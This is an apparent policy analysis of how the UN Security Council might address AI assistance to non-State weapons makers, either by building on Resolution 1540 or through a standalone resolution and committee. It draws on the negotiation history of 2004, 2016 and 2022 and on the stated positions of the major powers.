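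Pakistan's ambassador also argued that a Council in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was not the right body to oversee non-proliferation or disarmament, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. He denied that the threat from non-State actors was imminent.

On 8 April Brazil circulated an alternative text that avoided the word "non-proliferation" and referred instead to denying non-State actors access to the weapons. Brazil saw no need to invoke Chapter VII, since Article 25 already makes the Council's decisions binding, but it would accept a reference limited to the first three paragraphs. It also wanted the text to respect the independence of national congresses. The sponsors kept Chapter VII for the whole resolution. France's ambassador acknowledged widespread concern that this might authorize the use of force, and Spain's ambassador said the text gave nobody unlimited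 authority to use coercion.

The sponsors never agreed on how to describe the resolution. Spain's ambassador said the Council was "legislating for the entire international community", while France's stressed that the Council set goals and left each state free to choose its laws and penalties. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst's Chatham House briefing of September 2004, describes the text, like Spain's ambassador, as another "legislative" resolution.

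Algeria's position is the most useful for a sponsor of an AI duty. Its ambassador agreed that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate, but accepted that the Council could act exceptionally where no binding international standards existed and the threat was serious and urgent. He wanted a treaty to follow. AI assistance meets the first condition fairly well, since no treaty tells states what to require of AI developers. Urgency is harder to show while the best trial evidence is inconclusive, and a government opposed to the duty could repeat Pakistan's 2004 argument almost word for word. A review clause would help to answer both countries by marking the duty as temporary.

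### The negotiations of 2016

Russia's opening position in the 2016 review seemed to rule out any substantive new resolution. Its representative told the June consultations that the review should improve implementation within the existing mandate, but should not modify Resolution 1540 "or develop it through further resolutions". He said it was premature to add obligations because most countries had not met their existing ones. China's representative asked states not to introduce "complicated matters beyond the scope of the resolution".

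Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted more. Before the vote, Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) listed options including more active country visits by the experts, a stronger support structure and an indefinite mandate for the Committee. Spain proposed merging the experts with part of UNODA in a new non-proliferation directorate. The permanent members seemed wary that the directorate would reduce their influence, and there was general concern about the cost.

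Members argued over the review report for more than two months after seeing the first draft on 27 September. Russia sent an official from Moscow, who reportedly worked hard to weaken the report. Security Council Report's *Open Debate and Adoption of Resolution on the 1540 Comprehensive Review* (2016) describes disputes over how to refer to new threats, whether to mention chemical weapons in Syria, and how to discuss countries that had fallen behind without shaming them. The directorate was dropped, and the Council instead asked the Committee to consider the "efficiency and effectiveness" of its support.

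In an exchange that bears directly on AI, the United States had first proposed that the Committee consider recommending new obligations, including one to criminalize the activities in the resolution. Yet in 2004 Negroponte had described criminalization through domestic law as the most important obligation in the text. Paragraph 2 requires laws that "prohibit" these activities and doesn't use the word "crime", so Russia could object that criminalizing them would expand states' obligations. The US proposal supported this narrower reading because it sought an obligation that the United States had earlier said the text already contained.

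The Council avoided the question in the final text. It asked the Committee to discuss how best to enforce paragraph 2, without adding a duty to criminalize or denying that one already existed. A sponsor who asks for a "new" duty to punish knowing help through AI would repeat that mistake, and might not get such a harmless compromise.

The resolution was fairly easy to negotiate once members had agreed on the report, because the drafters reused its language. It included the paragraph on rapid advances in science and technology and kept a contentious one on outreach to parliamentarians, industry and academia. Seventy-seven states, including all fifteen Council members, co-sponsored Resolution 2325 (UN Security Council, 2017). Russia therefore co-sponsored a further resolution six months after arguing against developing the text through one.

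### The negotiations of 2022

The 2022 talks were rougher and more hurried. Mexico, which chaired the Committee, circulated a draft on 14 November, sixteen days before the mandate expired. After three revisions, it put the text under a silence procedure on 28 November, so it would stand unless a member objected by a deadline. Russia objected to an annex on the role of the experts and to a paragraph on women's participation in the Committee's work.

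According to Security Council Report, Albania, France, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted the annex, while China, India and Russia preferred to settle the matter inside the Committee. Mexico replaced the annex with an instruction to the Committee to review its internal guidelines by 30 April 2023. Russia then put forward its own draft, but withdrew it after Mexico moved the paragraph on women to the preamble. The Council adopted Mexico's text unanimously the next morning, with Russia as a co-sponsor.

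Russia's rival draft is the best evidence of what an unhappy permanent member would do. Russia had as much leverage as it was ever likely to have, because the deadline was a day away and every other member wanted a renewal. It used that leverage to propose renewing the mandates of the Committee and its experts with their tasks essentially unchanged.

Members also disagreed during the review over how to refer to new technology, and the report's recommendations were fairly general. But the objections that delayed the resolution itself were about experts and women's participation. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022) records that India welcomed the attention to emerging technologies after the vote. The United Kingdom regretted that one member had prevented stronger text on matters including proliferation finance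 (the funding of weapons purchases). Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee* identifies that member as Russia.

Neither the 2016 nor the 2022 resolution weakened a duty from 2004. Members cut proposals to strengthen the Committee, and both times the Council repeated that all states should implement Resolution 1540 fully. This is good evidence about what happens when some members want more and others want no change. It is weaker evidence about a binding duty on AI, which would affect commercial interests that were barely involved in either year and might give the objectors something to ask for in return.

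### What the law protects

A Council resolution doesn't change an earlier one unless the Council says so or the two clearly conflict. A failed draft leaves the existing text unchanged and doesn't settle how to read it. In its Namibia opinion, the ICJ observed that an international body that declines to adopt a proposal has not necessarily declared the opposite. Members may vote against a paragraph on AI because they think it premature, badly worded or already covered.

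The Committee is also safe, because its mandate and the Council's decision to provide it with experts run to 30 November 2032, whatever happens to an AI draft in 2027. Even when a renewal was due and members weren't ready, they kept the Committee going with two short extensions, in 2021 and 2022, which Security Council Report calls technical rollovers. Russia's ambassador said in *Explanation of vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia after the UNSC vote* that his country supported the second extension partly to maintain consensus, and wanted to keep the resolution's "non-proliferation and preventive character".

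### What a public failure could cost

Reopening the text could damage goodwill, which the law doesn't protect. A government that has told the Council that AI lies outside Resolution 1540 will find it awkward to approve a technical guide on AI models a year later. A veto would make this worse, because the General Assembly would then debate it and dozens of governments might state positions they had never needed to take.

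An aggrieved member can also retaliate easily in the Committee. It can hold up the programme of work, object to an expert's travel or reject a candidate, since the Committee approves the experts whom the Secretary-General appoints. The 2026 deadlock over committee chairs began with a dispute about Iran, so members do let one quarrel damage unrelated work.

The aftermath of the 2022 negotiation is some evidence of the risk. The compromise moved the dispute about the experts from the Council to the Committee, and members were still fighting over it three years later. But the dispute began before the negotiation, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had badly damaged relations across the Council, so it would be unfair to blame Mexico's draft.

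Staying silent about AI wouldn't guarantee agreement in the Committee either. In 2025 it failed to agree on a programme even though no AI resolution was in dispute. The danger of spillover is a good reason to consult privately and to avoid a vote that the sponsors expect to lose, but a weaker reason never to raise the subject.

### Peaceful uses and export controls

China is likely to ask for language on the peaceful use of technology, because it has done so at every stage. It asserted a right to the peaceful use of new technology in 2004 and 2016. After the 2022 vote, it asked the Committee to protect developing countries' access and strike a "better balance between security and development".

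The General Assembly took up the demand in December 2021, when it adopted Resolution 76/234 over the opposition of the United States and most European governments. The resolution, a Chinese initiative on peaceful uses, questions restrictions on exports to developing countries. A Council text on AI would give China an opportunity to bring up American limits on the sale of advanced chips, although those limits have little to do with terrorists.

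Pakistan objects to who writes the rules. In 2004 its ambassador said that the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, two export-control arrangements, did not accommodate the reality that Pakistan had nuclear weapons. He also said Pakistan would not accept any demand for access to its strategic facilities. An AI duty that relied on the Australia Group's lists would revive the complaint, because Pakistan, like China, is not a member. India, which shared many of Pakistan's objections in 2004, joined the Australia Group in 2018 and may now object less.

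Pakistan's ambassador also told the Council that biological weapons were the ones terrorists were most likely to acquire, and that a system to verify compliance with the ban on them was more essential than ever. His statement is a strong argument for acting on biological design tools. But a government could also use it to demand verification first, an issue that has divided the Biological Weapons Convention's members since talks on a protocol collapsed in 2001.

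Pakistan leaves the Council at the end of 2026, so in 2027 it would have to press these points from outside or through a sympathetic member, while China will still have a veto.

Sponsors can easily meet the demand on peaceful uses by repeating both halves of the 2004 preamble, the assurance about peaceful cooperation and the warning against using it as a cover for proliferation. The UN Security Council (2016) draft that became Resolution 2325 contains a similar warning. A binding paragraph that protected access to AI for peaceful purposes but omitted the warning would be dangerous, because an exporter could cite it to challenge a licence refusal under paragraph 3(d). The dispute would soon extend from AI models to fermenters and chemical precursors.

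### Drafting and timing

Sponsors should first protect the current reading. A paragraph to do this, offered here only as an illustration, might read:

> *Decides* that nothing in this resolution limits the obligations in resolution 1540 (2004), or implies that they did not already apply to assistance given through software or other technology;

Some members may refuse the second half because it endorses the broad reading. The sponsors could then fall back on a phrase that leaves everyone's position intact, such as "without prejudice to the interpretation of resolution 1540 (2004)". In speeches, they should say that the draft makes an existing duty more specific wherever that is true, and use the word "new" only for duties that are new, such as testing models before release.

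The draft should be short and limited to AI. Members who want more freedom for the experts or stronger rules on finance will see an AI resolution as a chance to add them, and Russia has resisted both before. The draft should also use language the Council has already used, such as "intangible transfers of technology". In 2016 Russia objected even to the phrase "nuclear, chemical and biological security", arguing that Resolution 1540 mentioned only physical protection, and "AI security" would invite a similar complaint.

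Sponsors should copy the 2016 sequence, in which the report came first and the resolution second. If the 2027 report contains even one sentence on AI assistance, they can build on words that China and Russia have accepted. Sponsors should speak to both governments early but show the elected members the same draft at the same time, because the months of talks among the permanent five in 2004 caused lasting resentment.

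It would also help if several governments reported laws on AI assistance to the Committee before anyone circulated a draft. A state that spoke against covering such assistance would then be contradicting existing practice. Because no mandate is about to expire, the sponsors could withdraw the draft without causing one to lapse. If they do, they should say publicly that they still think the 2004 text covers knowingly providing help through AI.

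### Signs that a negotiation is turning into a reopening

Hard bargaining over the AI paragraph is normal. The risk of reopening the 2004 text comes from amendments that affect its duties, and delegates can usually recognise these amendments from their wording.

| Proposed change | Effect on the 2004 text | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence noting that Resolution 1540 "does not address" AI | Puts the narrow reading in the Council's own words | Offer the neutral "without prejudice" phrase, and withdraw the draft if the sentence stays |
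| A right to peaceful uses in a binding paragraph, with no warning about misuse | Gives exporters an argument against paragraph 3(d) | Repeat both halves of the 2004 preamble |
| A definition of related materials limited to lists that all UN members have agreed | Removes national lists and those of the Australia Group | Leave the definition alone and define AI models separately |
| A requirement that assistance be intentional and for terrorist purposes | Narrows paragraph 2 for every kind of weapon | Confine any test of intent to the AI paragraph |
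| A vote made conditional on a committee chair or an expert's appointment | Leaves the duties intact but draws AI into other disputes | Suspend the talks until members have settled the appointment |

The clearest sign that the 2004 text might be reopened would be if a Council member refused to reaffirm the duties in that text, even though it accepted the rest of the new draft. Every Council member accepted that reaffirmation in 2016 and 2022, so a refusal would mean the negotiation was no longer about AI.

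## Setting up a separate AI resolution and committee

A standalone resolution would let the Security Council define its terms for AI instead of using the 2004 definitions in Resolution 1540. But it would start without reports, contacts or staff, and the Council would have to agree on a subject it has discussed since July 2023, apparently without adopting a resolution on it. A short resolution that covered only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and created no committee would have the best chance of adoption, but it would also differ least from a follow-up to Resolution 1540.

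Sponsors would have to settle eight matters, roughly in the order they would appear in the text:

1. the finding of a threat to peace
2. the AI systems and conduct in scope
3. who owes the duties
4. reporting
5. whether to create a committee
6. experts and budget
7. an end date
8. the relation to Resolution 1540

### The finding of a threat to peace

A standalone resolution could base its binding duties on the 2004 finding about proliferation, but other members would then ask why it wasn't a follow-up to Resolution 1540. The Council could instead make a new finding, either a narrow one that names only the use of AI by non-State actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or a broad one that names advanced AI itself.

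The Council has made findings about unusual threats before. In September 2014, it determined in Resolution 2177 that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. It didn't impose general duties under Chapter VII, so members can agree on a finding and still disagree about what should follow. But Ebola had already killed more than two thousand people by then, while the evidence on AI assistance is still thin.

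*Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists the meaning of AI for Article 39 among the Council's practical gaps and calls it underdeveloped. There is no settled view of what an AI-related threat to peace would look like. A broad finding would leave later Councils to decide what counts as a threat, and they could use it to justify measures against a company or country that had nothing to do with weapons. The governments with the largest AI industries have the most reason to reject a broad finding, so a sponsor should prefer the narrow one.

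### Which systems and conduct to cover

Only a standalone resolution could comfortably cover dangers unrelated to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In September 2025, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Guatemala's foreign minister said the Council could consider red lines for recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve their own successors), autonomous replication, and assistance in creating weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 1540 has some bearing on only the last of these.

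Each danger added to the resolution adds opposition from governments that dislike that part of the text. After the events of 2026, a delegation might reasonably ask why a resolution on AI should leave out cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) recounts that the technology executives who briefed the Council on 23 September included Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had suffered a cyberattack by an autonomous AI agent earlier in the year. But cyber security already has its own process in the General Assembly, which Russia and others want to protect.

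The main advantage of a new resolution is that it could define the systems it covers. Drafters could name model weights, hosted services and biological design tools directly. They could also drop the requirement, in the 2004 definition of related materials, that a control list cover an item before any duty applies to it. Defining the conduct by its effect would keep the text current for longer than listing model types would. For example, the resolution could cover giving a non-State actor substantial help towards a weapon, and leave governments to decide which technologies do that.

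### Who owes the duties

The Council would address states, which would regulate companies. A new resolution could divide the work among states according to what each can control. Every state would punish people who knowingly use AI to help a weapon-maker. A state where a developer is based would make sure the developer tests its advanced models before release, and a state where a company hosts a model would require the company to watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible. A country with no AI industry would need little more than a criminal law, which it should already have under Resolution 1540.

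Dividing the duties this way would spare most of the 193 members much unnecessary legislation. It is politically awkward, though, because the heaviest duties would fall on the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and either country can veto the text. In 2004, by contrast, the United States proposed rules that it thought it already met and that other countries didn't.

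### Reporting

Governments could report on their laws, as they do under Resolution 1540, on incidents, or on both. A report on laws takes months to prepare and changes little from year to year. A report of an incident, such as a company finding a customer using its model to work on a nerve agent, is useful only if it quickly reaches people who can act on it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for international reporting of serious safety incidents at the September 2026 briefing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

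A Council committee is a poor recipient for reports of sensitive incidents. Fifteen governments would read each report, and several would see a description of how somebody nearly made a weapon as an intelligence opportunity. The resolution could instead ask states to warn each other directly and report only yearly totals to the Council. The simplest way for states to report their laws would be to add a page to the reports they already send to the 1540 Committee.

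### A committee or none

Resolution 1887 shows that the Council can adopt a major text on weapons without creating a body to follow it up. Members adopted it unanimously in September 2009, at a summit chaired by President Barack Obama. It covers nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and the security of nuclear material. The Council didn't invoke Chapter VII and mostly urged or called upon states to act. It also reaffirmed Resolution 1540 and asked states to cooperate with the 1540 Committee, which gave that committee a little more support.

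In Resolution 1887, the Council called on states to raise their standards of nuclear security, with the aim of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, but it gave nobody the job of checking. The follow-up took place at the Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings held outside the UN between 2010 and 2016, where leaders announced specific steps such as giving up stocks of highly enriched uranium. Russia did not attend the last summit. It is hard to say how much the resolution contributed to these efforts, since Obama had already announced the four-year goal in a speech in Prague and would probably have held the first summit anyway.

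A resolution on AI without a committee would need a similar forum elsewhere. The most likely one is the G20, the group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. The British foreign secretary told the Security Council, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that his government would make AI central to that presidency and work towards a single set of global principles and standards. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, but most of the countries that would have to carry out a Council resolution do not.

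The Council could also adopt a standalone resolution on AI and assign follow-up to the 1540 Committee, much as it assigned follow-up on incitement and foreign fighters to the Counter-Terrorism Committee.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New AI committee | Members and experts can work on nothing but AI | Needs a chair, staff, money and working rules before it can start |
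| Follow-up by the 1540 Committee | Uses existing contacts and reports | Brings in the no-objection procedure and existing disputes |
| No committee | Quickest to agree, with no posts to fill | Nobody at the UN has to notice whether states comply |

The resolution's binding duties would apply from the day it was adopted, even if there were no committee. But without a committee, governments that did nothing would not be questioned, and governments that wanted help would have no obvious office to ask.

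Nine members of the Security Council could in theory set up a committee that only studies AI, even if a permanent member voted against it. The Charter lists the Council's power to create subsidiary organs, Article 29, among its rules on procedure, where the veto doesn't apply. In 1959 the Council set up a sub-committee on Laos this way over a Soviet negative vote, after its president had ruled the question procedural. This would be a bad way to start a body that needs cooperation from the countries where AI developers are based, and it couldn't produce binding duties.

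The Center on International Cooperation thinks a dedicated subsidiary body would require a consensus that the permanent members don't currently have, and it recommends adapting the Council's present tools. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) proposes an informal expert group on technology rather than a committee. The group could help members prepare for negotiations but couldn't call on states to report.

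### Chairs, experts and money

A new committee would have to wait for a chair along with other committees, because the deadlock of March 2026 had apparently not ended by early December. The previous year's delay was shorter. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2025), which announced the chairs for 2025, is dated 29 May.

Sponsors could try to keep the AI committee out of this dispute by naming its first chair when the Council adopts the resolution. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes a more general reform, in which the Council would announce the chairs it had agreed on while it negotiated the rest, instead of treating them all as one package. That would help both new and existing committees, but members that use the package as leverage have no reason to accept it.

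The Council can create a group of experts, but the General Assembly pays for it, because Article 17 of the Charter gives the Assembly control of the UN budget. Many of the governments that dislike the Council acting as a legislator would therefore have a say in how many experts an AI committee gets, at a time when the UN is cutting staff. Voluntary contributions could cover part of the shortfall, most obviously from rich countries and AI companies. But the committee would have trouble appearing impartial if it took money from companies whose governments it was monitoring. The sponsors should settle the number of posts, the source of the money and how the committee would recruit AI specialists before the vote.

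The Council could also let an AI committee decide by majority instead of using the no-objection procedure. Nothing in the Charter prevents this, but all fifteen members are used to being able to block committee decisions, and the permanent members would probably insist on keeping that power.

### How long Resolution 1540 took to get going

The early years of Resolution 1540 are the best guide to how fast a new system would start. The right-hand column applies the same pace to an AI resolution adopted on 30 November 2027, the day the comprehensive review is due. The reporting figures for one, five and twenty years are approximate.

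| Time since adoption | Under Resolution 1540 | Same pace for an AI resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 28 April 2004 | 30 November 2027 |
| Six months | First reports due, 28 October 2004 | End of May 2028 |
| Nine months to a year | First experts start work, early 2005 | Autumn 2028 |
| One year | More than 100 states have reported | November 2028 |
| Two years | 129 states have reported; the Committee's first mandate ends | November 2029 |
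| Five years | About 160 states have reported | November 2032 |
| Twenty years | About 185 states have reported | November 2047 |

The experts started work after the first reports were due. States had written those reports with little guidance on what the Committee wanted, and the experts then had little more than a year before the original mandate expired. An AI resolution could avoid this by setting the reporting deadline six months after the experts take up their posts. This would delay the first reports but should make them better.

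The Council moved much faster with Resolution 1373 on terrorism, adopted on 28 September 2001. Its committee had a chair within about a week, and all 191 UN members of the time had sent a first report by mid-2003. Governments had just seen thousands of people killed in New York and Washington, and few wanted to look indifferent. An AI resolution might start as quickly if it followed an attack, but one adopted as a precaution would more likely proceed slowly, as Resolution 1540 did.

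The slower path matters more for AI than it did for export controls. A law on shipping centrifuges written in 2004 was still useful in 2009, but by late 2032, when 160 governments would have described their AI laws, developers would have replaced the models of 2027 several times. A sponsor who wanted faster results would do better to focus on the few governments with large AI developers, asking them to report within six months and all others within two years.

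### The end date

The duties in Resolution 1540 have no end date, but the Council has always given the resolution's Committee a fixed term. An AI resolution could follow the same arrangement, or the Council could set an end date for the duties as well.

An expiry date for the duties changes who benefits from the veto. If the duties last indefinitely, any permanent member can keep them in force by vetoing a resolution to end them. If they lapse after five years, the Council needs a new resolution to extend them, which any permanent member can block. Governments worried about being stuck with bad rules will therefore ask for an expiry date, while those worried about losing good rules will resist one.

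The best compromise is probably to set a separate duration for each part. The ban on knowingly giving help is unlikely to become obsolete, so it needs no end date. Rules about testing and hosted services depend on technology that is hard to predict, so they could expire after four or five years unless the Council renews them. A committee could have an initial mandate of three years, which would allow for a slow start and still give members an early chance to close it if it achieved nothing.

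### The relation to Resolution 1540

National laws adopted under Resolution 1540 would stay in force if the Council adopted a separate resolution on AI. However, a new committee would start without the reports, matrices and national contacts built up since 2004, so it would have to ask 193 governments about those laws again. Many of these materials and contacts are out of date, so losing them would matter less than it might seem, but the loss would mainly affect countries with few officials.

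Two resolutions could also impose overlapping duties in different words. If the new resolution required states to punish people who "intentionally" use AI to help a terrorist build a weapon, a justice ministry might copy that word into its law. A manager who knew what a customer was doing but didn't care could then argue that the new law excluded him, although the ministry's older law on assistance would have covered him. Both resolutions would still bind the state, so it couldn't lawfully weaken the older rule, but a court applying national law might never consult either resolution.

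A standalone resolution also makes it easier to argue that Resolution 1540 never covered AI, because a new title, finding and definitions all suggest a separate subject, whereas a follow-up would treat AI as part of the old one. Resolution 2178 of 2014, on foreign fighters, offers a good answer to this argument. In it, the Council first recalled what it had decided about terrorism in 2001 and then set out more specific offences. Few lawyers would say that the Council was admitting that the 2001 text had allowed people to organise travel to terrorist camps.

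Sponsors could follow that pattern by recalling paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 immediately before the first new duty. They would also need a clause on how the two texts fit together. The wording here is only an illustration:

> *Decides* that the obligations in this resolution are additional to those in resolution 1540 (2004) and do not limit them, and that States may report once on measures that serve both;

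The second half is meant to help small administrations. If there were two committees, it would also give them a reason to share what they receive.

### What the Council has done on AI so far

The Council's formal work on AI began in July 2023, when Britain held the presidency. The United States organised the next formal meeting in December 2024, and South Korea made AI the subject of its presidency's main event in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

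| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | First formal meeting on AI |
| 21 October 2024 | Presidential statement on scientific developments |
| 19 December 2024 | Ministerial briefing on AI |
| 24–25 September 2025 | Open debate on AI |
| 31 December 2025 | Joint statement by four members |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue on AI in conflict prevention |
| 23 September 2026 | Briefing by the heads of AI companies |
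| 24 November 2026 | Open debate on conflict resolution and technology |

There is no public sign that the Council had adopted or formally circulated a resolution on AI by early December 2026, although members often share drafts privately. The closest thing to an agreed text is the presidential statement of October 2024, which Switzerland drafted and which needed the consent of all fifteen members. Security Council Report describes it as the Council's first product specifically about technology and peace and security. The statement imposed no duties, but in it members promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically, where appropriate.

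Early drafts of that statement encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports, and referred to expert advice and partnerships with scientists. Members removed all of this, along with a reference to the need to "anticipate" the effects of science. The Council couldn't agree to seek scientific advice even in a non-binding statement, so it would have to change considerably before it created a group of AI experts.

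Slovenia, whose Council term was ending, issued the joint statement of 31 December 2025 with Denmark, France and Greece. They recalled the Council's responsibility for peace and security and promised to keep AI's implications under review. The Stimson Center notes that they took no direct position on AI governance, and interprets their careful language as reflecting disagreement over whether the Council should have any role in it. A resolution needs nine votes, but only four members signed the statement, and of those only France will be on the Council in 2027.

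At these meetings, members have heard conflicting advice about how dangerous AI is. In July 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned them that a system that improves understanding of biology could also help construct biological weapons, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told them that current AI posed no significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks, and asked governments not to hinder open-source models, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Ministerial-level briefing on artificial intelligence (AI)*. The models have improved a great deal since then, but a delegation that opposes controls can still quote his assessment.

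By November 2026 the discussion had moved back towards warfare. Secretary-General António Guterres told the open debate that increasingly autonomous military capabilities were becoming accessible to non-State armed groups as well as states, and he mentioned the life sciences among the areas of concern, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. Most of his speech concerned weapons that select their own targets, disinformation and the race between companies and countries. Sponsors who open a general negotiation on AI should expect many members to want those subjects included.

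Past resolutions are not a reliable guide to how long an AI resolution would take. Security Council Report notes that the Council first discussed small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and adopted its first general resolution on them in 2013. Resolution 1540 took seven months, with the United States pushing hard throughout.

### American, Chinese and Russian positions

No permanent member is now pushing for AI rules as the United States pushed for Resolution 1540 in 2004. The United States has become the most outspoken opponent of international control. At the Council's debate in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said his government totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later he told the Council that dialogue there "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance"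 (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*).

The United States has taken the same position in General Assembly votes. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. The 2025 resolution mainly called for efforts to address military AI and for a three-day meeting, but the American delegation said that it risked starting down the path to a global governance regime. A Security Council committee on AI would be much closer to such a regime than that meeting.

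Washington objects to global governance of AI, but it still wants to keep these weapons from terrorists. In his speech to the General Assembly in September 2025, President Donald Trump proposed using AI to help verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. That is far from accepting regulation of American companies, but it suggests that Washington would be more receptive to a resolution about weapons than to one about AI. The American position has also changed quickly before. In December 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Council that "rules of the road" could reduce the risks of AI, and nine months later the Trump administration was rejecting global governance.

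China is more willing to take up the subject but sets more conditions. In 2025 it urged the Council to give due priority to the misuse of AI by terrorist groups, according to Security Council Report. At the November 2026 debate, its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology, but he also warned against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. Two months earlier, he had called on countries to promote open-source ecosystems. A standalone resolution would conflict with that call if it required tests before a developer could publish an open-weight model, but not if it covered only knowing help for terrorists.

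Russia objects mostly to the forum. Security Council Report says that Russia has questioned whether AI, as a broad subject, falls within the Council's mandate, and that it prefers bodies where every state has a seat. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union. The Russian technology site CNews reports that the draft included a warning against a few companies and states monopolising AI. Russia could cite the draft to argue that the Assembly is already dealing with the subject.

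The positions of the United States, China and Russia all make a standalone resolution harder to pass than a follow-up to Resolution 1540. The United States can more easily accept a text presented as counter-proliferation, China has asked for attention to terrorists, and Russia can't easily claim that Resolution 1540 lies outside the Council's mandate. Russia could still object to new duties in a follow-up, as it did in 2016. Agreeing on duties is difficult in either case, and a new committee would also raise American fears of global governance and Russian complaints about duplication.

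The United States or Russia can veto a Security Council resolution even if most of the General Assembly supports it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states supported talks on rules for autonomous weapons in October 2026, while the two countries were again among five that voted against. Sponsors can use such figures to embarrass the two governments, but cannot override their vetoes.

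### Public proposals for a new resolution

Morocco has come closest to proposing a separate AI resolution. In the September 2025 debate, it suggested that the Council consider an approach similar to Resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of non-State actors and terrorist groups, according to a footnote in Security Council Report's study. "Similar to" suggests a new resolution modelled on 1540 more than an extension of it, and "AI capabilities" covers more than help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Morocco wasn't a Council member at the time. It didn't say whether it wanted a committee, so a sponsor could cite its suggestion in support of a resolution with or without one.

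Guatemala justified its red lines by saying that such developments would threaten international peace and security. It didn't say whether the Council should declare the lines or enforce them. More than 200 prominent people, including scientists and former heads of government, had just published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. The signatories didn't specifically ask for a Council resolution.

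Amodei made the most practical suggestion at a meeting in September 2026. He proposed "narrow" agreements that every UN member could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, because he thought the risks were too big for any one company to manage, dpa-AFX reported. He also asked for common global standards for testing models. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in what those standards say, since they would bind his competitors and might be hardest on those that publish their models. Delangue, whose company distributes such models, told the same meeting that fear-based narratives were the wrong way to make decisions about AI.

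A narrow ban, perhaps a page long and with no committee, might well pass. It would add very little law, because Resolution 1540 and the Biological Weapons Convention already apply whatever tools weapons makers use. Common testing standards would add much more, but they are what the United States is least willing to accept from the Council.

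## Keeping the mandate in bounds and finding the expertise

Making the 1540 Committee responsible for AI raises two practical objections. Its work could extend far beyond the weapons it was created to deal with, and its experts may know too little about AI to be of much use. A short test of what falls within the mandate deals with most of the first objection. The strength of the second depends on the task. Six experts can record which countries have laws on AI assistance, but they probably can't judge whether a company's safeguards work. A new committee would face slightly different versions of both problems.

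### What members have said about scope

Russia has objected most clearly. In August 2025 its delegate told the Council that the Committee must act strictly within its mandate. According to the United Nations, the delegate called it unacceptable to artificially introduce topics such as the fight against terrorism, digital development, information security and sanctions, and rejected giving the Committee "control and oversight". At the Council's 10122nd meeting, in March 2026, Russia objected to bringing in new technologies.

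Terrorism is an odd item on that list, because paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 mentions terrorist purposes. Russia presumably means general counter-terrorism work, which has its own committee. Its complaint about digital development could likewise be about technology as a separate subject, which would leave room to discuss chatbots in connection with nerve agents. The March objection is harder to interpret that narrowly.

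Russia's insistence on the mandate can also help a sponsor. In *Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a Joint Briefing* (November 2025), Russia welcomed cooperation between Council committees "in strict accordance with the relevant UNSC resolutions". Those resolutions include 2663, which Russia co-sponsored. A member that wants the Committee to follow its mandate strictly can hardly ask it to ignore that resolution's paragraphs on science and technology.

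China usually emphasizes peaceful uses, and in August 2025 it asked governments to lift restrictions on developing countries' peaceful use of technology. At the March 2026 meeting, however, it urged all states to regulate AI and other technologies so that nobody misuses them for proliferation. A sponsor can cite that statement on the importance of the subject but not on who should handle it, because China was addressing states and not the Committee.

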